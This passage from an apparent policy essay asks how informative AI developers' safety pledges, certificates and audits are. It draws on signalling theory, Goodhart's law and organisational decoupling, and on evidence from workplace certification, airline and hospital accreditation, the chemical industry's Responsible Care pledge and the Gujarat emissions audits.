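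Raising the cost of the pledge equally for all developers wouldn't make it more informative. If signing cost everyone 9, both types would still sign, and if it cost 11, neither would. A signal's value depends on the difference in cost between safe and unsafe developers, so even a quick check can be informative. For example, a customer could ask for a list of the past year's close calls, with dates and what the company changed after each. The customer would need perhaps an hour to read it. A developer that keeps such a log can send it in an afternoon, while one that doesn't would have to invent a year of consistent records and hope that no employee contradicts them.

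Separation also depends on the size of the reward. If a government contract raises the benefit from 10 to 20, the unsafe developer gains 5 by spending 15 to accept inspections, and the two types look alike again. The outsider then loses the signal, but still gains a safer developer if the 15 goes to real improvements rather than a convincing performance.

Spence's employers eventually see how productive their workers are and can drop mistaken beliefs. People who judge AI developers lack this big advantage because serious AI accidents are too rare to correct their beliefs. Spence also assumed that applicants enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honest signalling, but the leading AI developers repeatedly release models under the same name, so a reputation for accurate statements should be valuable to them.

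### Effort moves to whatever counts

Rewarding an indicator can also make a developer less safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In the main version of the model the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. (One teacher in South Carolina went further, and in 1989 was caught giving pupils the answers.)

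Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding an activity becomes harder to justify as the activities competing with it become harder to measure. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well.

A safety team might spend 300 hours a week investigating strange behaviour in the company's models and 100 hours writing documents. If a published rating counts the documents, and customers choose developers by that rating, the team may shift to spending 200 hours on each. The company's score then goes up without anyone lying or faking documents, but the team spends a third less time on investigations. This can happen even at a conscientious developer, because it needs customers as much as a careless one does.

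Their model suggests fixing this by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to somebody else, with strong incentives only for the first. An AI developer could let a policy team handle the rating while its engineers keep investigating. That would protect the engineers' time, but the rating would then mainly measure the policy team. A flat wage is also harder to recommend here than in a school, because most teachers would presumably keep teaching without a bonus, while a careless developer with no reward for safety might do very little about it.

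Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, look at the problem from the observer's side. In their model people differ in two hidden ways. The natural action, η, is what someone would do if nothing depended on it. Gaming ability, γ, is how much that person changes their behaviour to get a reward. The observer sees only

x = η + *m*βγ

where β is how strongly the reward depends on what the observer sees, and *m* is how easy that thing is to manipulate in general.

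Consider two invented developers, with *m* = 1. A careful start-up would score 6 on a safety checklist if nobody were looking, and has a gaming ability of 1. A large company would score 3, but its big policy team gives it a gaming ability of 5. If little depends on the checklist, say β = 0.2, the start-up scores 6.2 and the large company 4. If β = 1, the start-up scores 7 and the large company 8. The large company ranks first whenever β is above 0.75, so the checklist gives the wrong ranking when people rely on it heavily.

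*Muddled Information* (2019), an earlier paper by the same economists, shows more generally that as the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about people's ability to game the measure and less about how they would act without the reward. Showing the behaviour to more people can also make it less informative for those who were already watching. For example, an insurer that privately collects drill records from developers might find them less useful once investors and journalists also read them.

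This is consistent with Spence. Frankel and Kartik accept that an observer can learn everything from a signal when people differ in only one hidden respect and the better type finds the signal easier to send. AI developers differ in more than one, because skill at producing safety documents varies for reasons unrelated to safety. However, gaming is pure waste in the model, and that seems too pessimistic for indicators such as emergency drills, which are useful whatever the motive.

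### Four forms of Goodhart's law

People often call all of this Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which call for different responses.

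Regressional Goodhart occurs even when developers are honest and nobody rewards them for their scores. A safety score reflects both a developer's actual safety and noise, so the developer with the highest score was probably also lucky. If noise accounts for half of the variance in a safety rating, and both parts follow a normal distribution, a developer rated 20 points above average is on average only 10 points safer than average. This affects every imperfect measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction.

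In extremal Goodhart, an indicator tracks safety within its ordinary range but not outside it. Among developers with up to fifty pages of safety procedures, those with more pages may well be more careful, but at a developer with three thousand pages, an engineer probably can't find the rule that applies. Nobody could predict this from data on the shorter manuals, so it is harder to correct for than noise.

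Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the indicator without changing the property behind it. A venture fund might notice that careful developers tend to have a chief safety officer, and then require every company it invests in to appoint one. Soon they all have one, but some of the officers have no influence, even though everyone involved may have meant well. The fund can then no longer use the post to tell which companies are careful.

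Adversarial Goodhart involves people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. If a customer pays an AI developer a bonus for every safety defect it fixes, the developer's engineers can report trivial defects, or even leave easy ones in the product to fix later. The number of fixes then rises even though the product may get worse.

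El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising a measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that which case applies depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, with a long tail making harm more likely. This suggests that, in judging AI developers, typical exaggeration matters less than the rare company whose paperwork is far better than its practice, because selecting for the most impressive paperwork is likely to pick that company.

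### Policies that stay on paper

The developers in these models respond to incentives deliberately, but a gap between policy and practice can also open without anyone planning it. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) traces this idea to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because the outside world expects them. For example, a factory puts up no-smoking signs and sets up a safety department partly because a court might otherwise find it negligent. Meeting every such expectation in full would interfere with the work, so managers keep the formal structure and let staff do the job as they see fit. Sociologists call a lasting gap of this kind decoupling.

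Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations with such gaps to avoid close inspection, and outsiders to go along with this, because inspection undermines the appearance of good faith that both sides depend on. If they were right, a developer's willingness to let inspectors in is better evidence of safety than its policies are. This fits the invented costs above.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, staff don't carry out the policy. For example, an AI developer might promise not to launch a model without its safety team's approval, then launch one without asking the team. In means–ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy, but it does little to achieve its goal. The safety team might run every promised test on time, even though none of the tests can detect the ability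 that makes the model dangerous.

An auditor who compares records with promises would catch the missing approvals but pass the useless tests. Bromley and Powell think that the gap between means and ends has become more common and more serious than the gap between policy and practice, because organisations are under growing pressure to do what their policies say. They expect it to make internal structures increasingly complicated, lead to constant reform and divert resources from the organisation's main goals. Outsiders who press developers to follow their policies should therefore also ask whether the policies would work.

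Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some had written one because a funder required it, and others because a board member or consultant had suggested it. Some managers believed fervently in their plans, while others never managed to put them into practice. The documents called strategic plans also varied widely. An outsider who recorded only whether each organisation had a plan would have missed these differences.

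Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, regards new units set up to manage outside audits as a first sign of decoupling, in which a company's formal structures are separated from its actual work. The White House accord calls for units of roughly this type, including a board committee. An organisation chart would not show whether such a committee could stop a launch or would only keep auditors busy while the rest of the company works as before.

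Firms can decouple policy from practice without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. They found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without intent. For example, an AI developer's head office could write a testing policy in good faith that a team in another country never reads.

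There is also evidence that formal policies can reflect what an organisation already does. Desai (2026) followed a nationwide panel of US law enforcement agencies and found that agencies that already did more community policing were more likely to write a formal policy on it. But the link was weaker at agencies under competing pressures, and AI developers are probably more like those agencies, since investors, governments and rivals all make demands on them.

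### Can an insincere policy become binding?

Even a policy that a company adopts for show may change how it behaves later. For example, an OpenAI employee who suffers retaliation can now point to a published rule against it. New staff may join because of a policy and quote it in meetings. Investors may sue if the company falsely described its testing when it sold them shares. Journalists can quote the promise a company broke, which makes a better story than a general complaint that the company is careless.

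Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, examine this possibility in the case of the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance large projects. They trace how such a standard can move from formal adoption to general acceptance. In their account, a bank that has justified itself in moral terms finds it awkward to back out, and its commitment grows by small steps.

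*Talk, but don't talk too much* provides broader evidence from 820 large US companies over 15 years. Talk about sustainability led first to symbolic action and later to substantive action, which supports the optimists. But the relation was an inverted U, so beyond a certain point more talk went with less change. Close monitoring by outsiders amplified this pattern. The study measured talk by analysing text and concerns sustainability, so we can't use it to locate the turning point for AI safety.

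Researchers disagree about whether more transparency would help. According to *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility*, many researchers assume that transparency forces companies to follow their policies, while work on learning and social control suggests that opacity can help. One plausible reason is that a company may be more willing to make a demanding commitment if nobody will punish it for falling short in the first year.

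The argument works best for specific promises. Staff and critics can hold a developer to a promise to have an outside group test every model before launch much more easily than to a statement that it takes safety seriously. A developer can also rewrite its policy, although journalists may notice that too.

Policies can improve developers, though, without giving an outsider much help in identifying the strong ones. Suppose that one in ten of the 630 weak developers with a policy becomes strong over five years because of it. A regulator should welcome those 63 improvements. The probability that a developer with a policy is strong rises from 31 to 38 per cent. But the share of strong developers among all 1,000 also rises, from 30 to 36 per cent, so the policy still hardly helps an investor tell strong developers from weak ones.

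### Defences against gaming

The simplest defence is to look at what a developer did before anyone rewarded developers for doing it. Spence called attributes that people can't alter, such as age, "indices", and those they can alter "signals". A developer can hide what happened in a 2023 launch, but it can no longer change it. Past launches are therefore close to an index, although they go out of date as evidence.

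Another defence is to rely on the indicator less than the data seem to justify. In an illustration by Frankel and Kartik, an observer who ignores gaming gives the data a weight of 1. If the observer keeps re-estimating the weight as people respond, the weight might settle at 0.7. Committing to a weight of 0.6 would be better still, because people would game less and the data would become more accurate. The commitment is hard to keep, since the improved data would then justify a weight of 0.75. Competition makes it harder. For example, a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores loses business to banks that don't. A government, or a rating body that many investors share, is probably better able than a single investor to keep the commitment.

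Outside assessors could also keep their indicators secret, so that developers don't know what to aim for. This could work well once, but the few leading developers would soon tell each other what the assessors had asked for. Secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking the assessors' judgement, and a well-meaning developer can't learn from a standard it never sees.

Rotating the questions avoids some of these problems. Assessors could publish fifty questions about a developer's practices and check a random five each year, which is a tenth of the work of checking them all. A developer that meets the standard on 48 questions would pass all five checks about 81 per cent of the time, and one that meets it on only 25 would do so about 2.5 per cent of the time, so a clean result is about 32 times as likely at the better developer. But if all fifty questions concern documents, a good policy team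 can prepare for every one of them. And if nobody knows how to measure whether managers listen to bad news, rotating the other questions won't help with that.

Random checks can stop developers from preparing for a particular day. An assessor learns more about the duty roster from an unannounced drill at three in the morning than from one scheduled a month ahead. Frankel and Kartik cite several theoretical papers in which noisy tests or randomised rewards reduce gaming, but how well randomisation would work at AI developers is an open question. With so few companies, chance also matters more, and a careless developer might escape inspection for years.

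Penalties for false statements can make even a cheap pledge informative. In the earlier example, a signature costs 1 and brings a benefit of 10. Suppose inspectors visit one signatory in five each year, and any developer whose statement proves false loses the benefit and pays a fine of 50. A developer that signs dishonestly can then expect to lose 3 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 − 1 = −3), while an honest one still gains 9 if the inspectors make no mistakes. The signature is now a good signal in Spence's sense because lying costs more than telling the truth. If inspectors visited only one signatory in twenty, however, a liar could expect to gain 6, and the fine would have to exceed 170 to deter lying.

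Such a penalty can only apply to a statement that someone could show to be false, such as "an outside group tested every model we released this year before launch," and not to a vague one like "we put safety first." Developers facing fines would therefore have a reason to write vaguely or publish less. Heavy fines might also punish companies that were muddling through, like some of those Crilly and colleagues studied, so it seems sensible to let developers avoid a fine by promptly correcting an honest mistake.

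Outsiders could deal with vagueness by writing a specific statement and asking every developer to sign it. If nearly every safe developer could truthfully sign, a refusal would be strong evidence against the developer.

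## Certificates, registries and audits compared with outcomes in other industries

The models in the last section explain how an indicator can lose its value, but we need data to learn how informative real certificates and pledges are. AI developers are too few and too new to provide enough of it. Older industries have issued certificates for decades and also recorded their injuries, crashes, deaths or emissions, so researchers can compare the two.

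A certified firm can have fewer accidents than an uncertified one because safer firms are more likely to seek the certificate (a selection effect) or because earning it makes a firm safer (a treatment effect). Either effect makes the certificate useful to a customer choosing a supplier. A regulator who makes the certificate compulsory can rely only on the treatment effect, because a certificate that every firm must hold no longer distinguishes the safer ones.

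### Workplace safety certificates

OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001, was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. It required certain processes and procedures but set no limit on injuries, so a dangerous workplace with good procedures could hold a certificate. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, checked whether certified workplaces in the United States were safer. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data on individual workplaces from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

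The researchers found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They estimated that certification then reduced the number of cases by 20 per cent, and the number that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

To separate the two effects, they matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how the two changed over time. If cases fell from 10 to 7 at certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at their matches, they would attribute two of the three avoided cases to certification. The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Prioritizing people* (2022), a brochure from a company that sells certification.

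Matching can adjust only for differences that the researchers observe. A new plant manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and replace the guards on the machines in the same year. The certificate's estimated effect would then include deaths and injuries that the new guards prevented. Employers also record these injuries themselves, so a change in record-keeping could look like a change in safety.

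An invented example shows why customers and regulators should use different figures. Suppose ordinary workplaces have 10 cases a year, those about to seek certification have 9, and certification cuts that by 20 per cent, to 7.2. A customer who picks a certified supplier gets 28 per cent fewer cases than at an ordinary workplace. But a regulator who makes every firm get certified should expect a fall of at most 20 per cent, and probably less, since firms that don't want a certificate may put less work into it.

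Results from Spain are much less flattering. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, used a national survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had the certificate. These were the average numbers of accidents per 1,000 employees:

| Type of accident | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
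| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, with a rate about thirteen times as high at certified firms. This does not show that certification causes deaths. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certification was more common in the more dangerous sectors, where firms have more reason to show customers and regulators that they take safety seriously. Fatal accidents are also so rare that a few can change the rate a lot, and the data came mainly from interviews with managers.

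The American and Spanish results can both be true, because the American comparison was between similar workplaces, while the Spanish figures combine all sectors. A certificate may well help a customer choose between two scaffolding firms, but mislead someone comparing a certified scaffolding firm with an uncertified insurance office. AI developers also differ in how dangerous their work is. A company training the most capable models has more reason to collect certificates than one building a simple chatbot on another company's model, but it may still be riskier.

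Earlier research on whether certification reduces accidents is inconclusive. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues list studies that found fewer accidents after certification at 149 Spanish and 37 Croatian companies, and others that found no improvement at six companies in Iran and four in Colombia. Six companies are far too few to detect a 20 per cent change in accidents, and a study of similarly few AI developers would have the same limitation.

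### The airline registry

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, keeps a registry of airlines that have passed its Operational Safety Audit. IATA (2026) reports that in 2025 airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55. The audit manual contains 916 standards, and IATA counted 449 airlines on the registry in May 2026.

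Chance is unlikely to explain this large difference. Registry airlines had 30 of the year's 51 accidents but flew nearly four fifths of the flights. If accidents are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two accident rates is about 1.5 to 4.5. According to IATA, the registry airlines' record has been almost three times better since 2005.

IATA says this demonstrates that global standards improve safety, but the figures can't show that. Airlines on the registry may fly newer aircraft, use better airports or answer to stricter national regulators. Fifteen of the 51 accidents involved turboprops, which often serve short routes and small airfields. The published rates don't adjust for any of this, and IATA is assessing the value of its own audit. A registry entry is still useful to passengers choosing an airline, since they don't need to know why an airline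 is safer.

Another reason for caution is that, by IATA's own figures, registered airlines that are not IATA members appear to have had a higher accident rate in 2025 than airlines not on the registry. All IATA members that can undergo the audit are on the registry, along with 94 non-members. IATA reports that its members had 21 accidents in 2025, or 0.72 per million flights, which implies about 29 million flights. Registry airlines as a whole had 30, or 0.98 per million, which implies just under 31 million flights. The difference is nine accidents in only one or two million flights for the registered non-members.

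This estimate is very rough because it uses rounded rates, a few IATA members can't take the audit, and the same subtraction for 2023 and 2024 leaves only one accident each year. But it suggests that much of the registry's good record may come from IATA's members, most of them established airlines, and that registration may be weaker evidence of safety for a small airline outside the association.

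Even in aviation, the comparison depends on counting minor events. Only eight of the 51 accidents in 2025 killed anyone, so there is much less evidence about the registry's record on fatal accidents than on accidents in general.

### Accredited hospitals

US hospitals that want to treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, can either get accreditation from a private body or have the state survey them. The largest private accreditor is the Joint Commission. A comparison of 3,337 accredited and 1,063 state-surveyed hospitals covers more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over.

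For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, against 10.6 per cent at state-surveyed hospitals. The difference had a P value of 0.03, which missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. If accreditation caused the whole difference, it would save about one patient in 250. Death rates after six types of surgery were the same, at 2.4 per cent. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer medical readmissions, at 22.4 against 23.2 per cent, but patients rated the state-surveyed hospitals slightly higher.

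Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, criticises this comparison, which Lam and colleagues published in *The BMJ*. His column for US surgeons also presents the Joint Commission's view. Ninety-three per cent of the state-surveyed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, while 66 per cent of the Joint Commission-accredited hospitals had more than 100. Large hospitals treat the sickest patients, but the billing data did not record how ill each patient was. Four of the six operations are also rare in small hospitals, so the surgical result depends almost entirely on hip replacements.

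These are good objections, but Pellegrini also uses the data to argue that accreditation works. He multiplies the differences by more than three million patients and gets 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions. If the hospitals are too different to compare, he can't attribute these reductions to accreditation. He could answer that sicker patients make accredited hospitals look worse than they are, so the true benefit is larger. But large hospitals also have more specialists and equipment, which would save lives even without accreditation. Comparing hospitals of similar size would help separate these explanations.

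Other research is somewhat more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen found a positive effect, five found none, and no study concluded that accreditation was harmful overall. But the comparative studies that found lower mortality covered only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish. Several of them compared hospitals by how many of the standards they met, which is more informative than whether they passed, and found fewer deaths at those with high compliance.

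The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by its competitor DNV on 24 measures. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and 24 tests at the 5 per cent level would produce about one such result by chance.

### The chemical industry's pledge

Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry, resembles the pledges that AI developers sign. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

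Members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. They chose their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outside party had to verify the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

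To see whether members behaved differently, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, to which US factories have reported their emissions of listed chemicals since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, up to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. Each facility's score was the difference between that estimate and its reported emissions.

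Firms with worse scores were more likely to be members, as were large firms, firms with well-known names and firms in dirtier branches. This makes sense if a pledge works as insurance, because a firm that expects trouble gains more from looking responsible. An investor who took membership as a sign of cleaner production would have been misled.

Members didn't improve faster than other firms either. In King and Lenox's simpler regressions, they improved more slowly by 0.045 a year, a small gap given that firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.40. The gap was no longer statistically significant when each firm was compared only with itself over time, but that stricter test has little data because it relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it didn't speed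 up improvement.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, so a member could truthfully have said that its emissions had fallen since it signed. But after 1990 the rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points a year among firms that hadn't signed and by less than two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention toward firms outside it. Similarly, if AI developers all get better at testing models for reasons unrelated to any pledge, a signatory's improvement won't show that its pledge worked.

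The study could make members look worse than they were. They may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, or employed fewer people for the same output, either of which would make their emissions look high for their size. The regressions also explain only a small part of the differences in improvement between firms.

The programme looks better on accidents. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites research by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran that found a significant decline in accidents among participants between 1988 and 2001. The pledge may therefore have been a poor indicator of pollution but a reasonable one of workplace safety. A chemical plant can protect its workers well while releasing a lot of waste, so treating "responsible" as one property can mislead.

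From 2005, members had to obtain independent certification. Li and colleagues compared members' facilities with similar non-member facilities before and after the change, using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. They found no significant effect on accidents. Other research they cite found larger cuts in pollution at members' facilities after certification began. They explain the difference by arguing that certification helps where a programme had been failing and adds little where members were already doing well. That is plausible, but accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

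A few days of telephone calls revealed more about members' conduct than the membership list did. Members had promised to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, called 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about those policies. Li and colleagues report that 58 per cent responded and 17 per cent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the facilities called. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only 25 per cent were willing and able to give the information the programme required.

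In a later article for the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that more successful programmes face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance impartially (often through third parties), and have a forum for changing the rules.

### Signs of neglect on computer networks

Firms obtain all the indicators discussed so far to show to others. Outsiders can also observe signs in computer networks that nobody produced for an audience. Without asking the owner, they can scan the internet for mail servers that forward messages for anyone, or for address servers with unsafe settings. These faults aren't always dangerous in themselves, but they suggest that nobody is looking after the network.

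Researchers have combined several such symptoms into a mismanagement score for whole networks and compared it with 12 blacklists of addresses that send spam, host phishing pages or malware, or scan other computers for weaknesses. The correlation was 0.64, which is strong for a measure that needs no cooperation from the network's owner. This correlation doesn't prove that poor management causes the abuse, because mismanagement also varied by region, and differences in money or local skills might explain part of both.

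*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tried to forecast which organisations would suffer a security breach, using 258 features that anyone can measure from outside. These included signs of misconfiguration and records of malicious traffic coming from the organisation's network. The researchers trained a program on these features and tested it on reported incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. It flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that had a breach and 10 per cent of those that didn't.

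A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of 9, compared with 1.58 for a published safety policy in the earlier invented example. Signs of mismanagement received the largest weight in the model, about a third of the total, but they were useful predictors only when combined with the other features. This is a reason to doubt that any single fact about a company, however well chosen, will be a good indicator.

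Even with a ratio of 9, most warnings can be false. Suppose that 1 in 100 organisations has a reported breach in a given year. Among 10,000 organisations, the program would flag 90 of the 100 that have one and 990 of the 9,900 that don't, so about one in twelve flagged organisations would have a breach. For unflagged organisations, the risk would be about one in 900. An insurer with thousands of customers can profit from knowing this difference in risk, but a journalist who accused every flagged company of negligence would usually be wrong.

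Liu and colleagues relied on incidents that became known, so an organisation that never notices a break-in counts as safe. Careless organisations are presumably worse at noticing break-ins, so the true link between neglect and breaches could be stronger than the measured one. The study could also overstate the link, because the press is more likely to cover a breach at a large organisation, and large organisations have more equipment to misconfigure.

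If insurers began to base premiums on these scores, some firms would pay a contractor to fix the visible faults and leave everything else alone. That would make forecasts based on the scores less accurate, as the last section's models predict, although closing an open mail server would still be a small improvement.

### Who chooses the auditor

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, private auditors measure the emissions of certain plants and report them to the regulator. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system was largely corrupt, with auditors systematically reporting readings just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher.

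Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that randomly assigned plants to the old audit system or a new one. In the new system, plants no longer picked their auditor. Auditors received a set fee from a central pool, and other inspectors checked their work by measuring some of the same chimneys and pipes again. Auditors then reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that should have failed. The plants also reduced their pollution.

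The plants that changed systems were chosen at random, which rules out selection effects and makes the experiment stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of certified and uncertified firms. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random, from the new way of paying them or from the repeat measurements. Emissions are also much easier to remeasure than most of what an AI auditor would examine.

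The same certificate can be almost no evidence of compliance or fairly strong evidence, depending on who pays for it. Suppose 100 plants comply with the limit, 100 don't, and all the compliant ones pass. If auditors who want to be hired again also pass 90 of the non-compliant plants, a pass raises the probability that a plant complies from 50 to 53 per cent. If honest auditors pass just 20 of them, it rises to 83 per cent. A reader can't tell these cases apart unless the certificate also lists who chose the auditor.

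Pollution also fell, although Duflo and colleagues changed only the audits. The plants presumably polluted less because an accurate reading could now reach a regulator with the power to punish them. An auditor who reported honestly to a plant's own management might have had much less effect.

### What happens during an inspection

The Joint Commission inspects US hospitals without warning. Fox News reports that many hospitals quickly alert their staff and hold training sessions when inspectors arrive. It also quotes Michael Barnett, a researcher who studied the inspections, as saying that more than 98 per cent of hospitals pass.

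Nearly every hospital passes, so a patient learns almost nothing from knowing that one has passed, although a failure would be informative. A safety policy is similarly uninformative when nearly every developer publishes one.

Barnett and his colleagues compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted to the same 1,984 hospitals in the three weeks before and after, without using the inspection results. Hospitals don't choose the inspection week, so the two groups of patients should be similar, and their recorded characteristics were. About 245,000 patients arrived during inspections and 1.46 million in the surrounding weeks.

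Within 30 days, 7.03 per cent of patients admitted during inspections had died, against 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That difference equals roughly 290 fewer deaths among everyone admitted in inspection weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted difference was 0.38 points.

Hospitals are thus slightly safer while inspectors are on site and return to normal afterwards. The confidence interval for the difference comes close to zero, but when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the actual difference was larger than 99.5 per cent of those produced by the shuffled dates. The researchers could not determine what staff did differently. Infections, deaths after cardiac arrest and the standard indicators of patient safety did not change significantly.

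Hospitals can evidently improve at short notice and keep it up for a week, which weakens the argument that an unsafe company would have to look safe all year to pass unannounced visits. An inspector at an AI developer could find everyone following the release procedure that week. Records from before the visit, such as the log of the previous ten releases, would be harder to improve in time.

Encouragingly, the extra effort hospitals made for inspectors also seems to have saved lives. Unlike a pollution reading that an auditor invents, that effort included some real care. Workplace inspections may do more lasting good. According to ISHN's *Study* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied inspections that California's workplace safety agency assigns at random, and found that they improved safety without destroying jobs. Because the workplaces were selected at random, the study tests the effect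 of inspections, but it doesn't show whether a workplace that passes one is safer than others.

### What the informative indicators have in common

These study designs support different conclusions. The airline and hospital comparisons show whether a credential goes with better outcomes, but not why. The matched study of OHSAS 18001 separates selection from improvement, provided the matching leaves out nothing important. King and Lenox had emissions data from before the pledge existed, so they could see that members hadn't improved faster than non-members. The breach forecasts are useful even if the causes are unknown. The experiment in Gujarat and the hospital inspections give the best evidence of how audits affect behaviour, but a customer can't use that evidence alone to decide which company to trust.

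Spence's theory of signals implies that a certificate should give outsiders more information than a pledge without checks or penalties. But we couldn't have predicted from the theory alone that the certificate would be associated with 20 per cent fewer injuries, or that the pledge would mislead people about pollution while perhaps providing some evidence about accidents.

Indicators that arise as by-products of daily work have an advantage because nobody made them to impress outsiders. AI developers produce some of these indicators. They have computer networks, for example, so an outsider could already apply Liu and colleagues' method to them. A low risk of a breach would reassure anyone worried about model theft, but it would be much weaker evidence that managers listen when a safety team wants to stop a launch. No study has yet linked a visible by-product to that behavior. The time a company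 takes to fix a flaw reported by an outside researcher might be better evidence, since it shows how the company handles unwelcome news.

Independent checking of AI developers is feasible, but it depends on details such as who chooses and pays the auditors. The White House accord calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator. If each company chooses and pays its own, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. A government could instead collect the fees, assign the auditors and have a second team repeat some of the tests. But only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, so the government would have few auditors to choose from, and many of them will want to keep good relations with the developers.

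An auditor also needs an outside authority to report to. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry association that ran Responsible Care had no comparable regulator to support it. An AI auditor who can report a serious problem only to the company's board is closer to the chemical association's position.

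AI developers are too few to meet the condition of having many cases. If 300 workplaces have five injuries each in a year, a 20 per cent fall means 300 fewer injuries, while chance would typically move the total by about 40. If ten developers have one serious incident each, a 20 per cent fall means two fewer incidents, while chance would typically move the total by about three. Treating each model release as a separate case would help somewhat, but the releases would still come from only ten companies.

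Researchers also need an outcome that the firm can't easily hide. Deaths of Medicare patients appear in federal records, and airlines can't conceal a crash. Breaches are easier to miss. Factories report their own emissions, but US law requires them to do so. King and Lenox point out that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because it relied on elaborate public reporting rules in one of the country's most closely measured industries. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be a duty to report incidents and close calls under a common definition, with penalties for leaving them out.

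Such reporting is most useful if it begins before the pledge. The Toxic Release Inventory started two years before Responsible Care, so researchers knew how members had behaved before they signed. For the companies that signed the accord in September 2026, any record of their earlier behavior would have to come from their own files.

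## Accidents at organisations with good records

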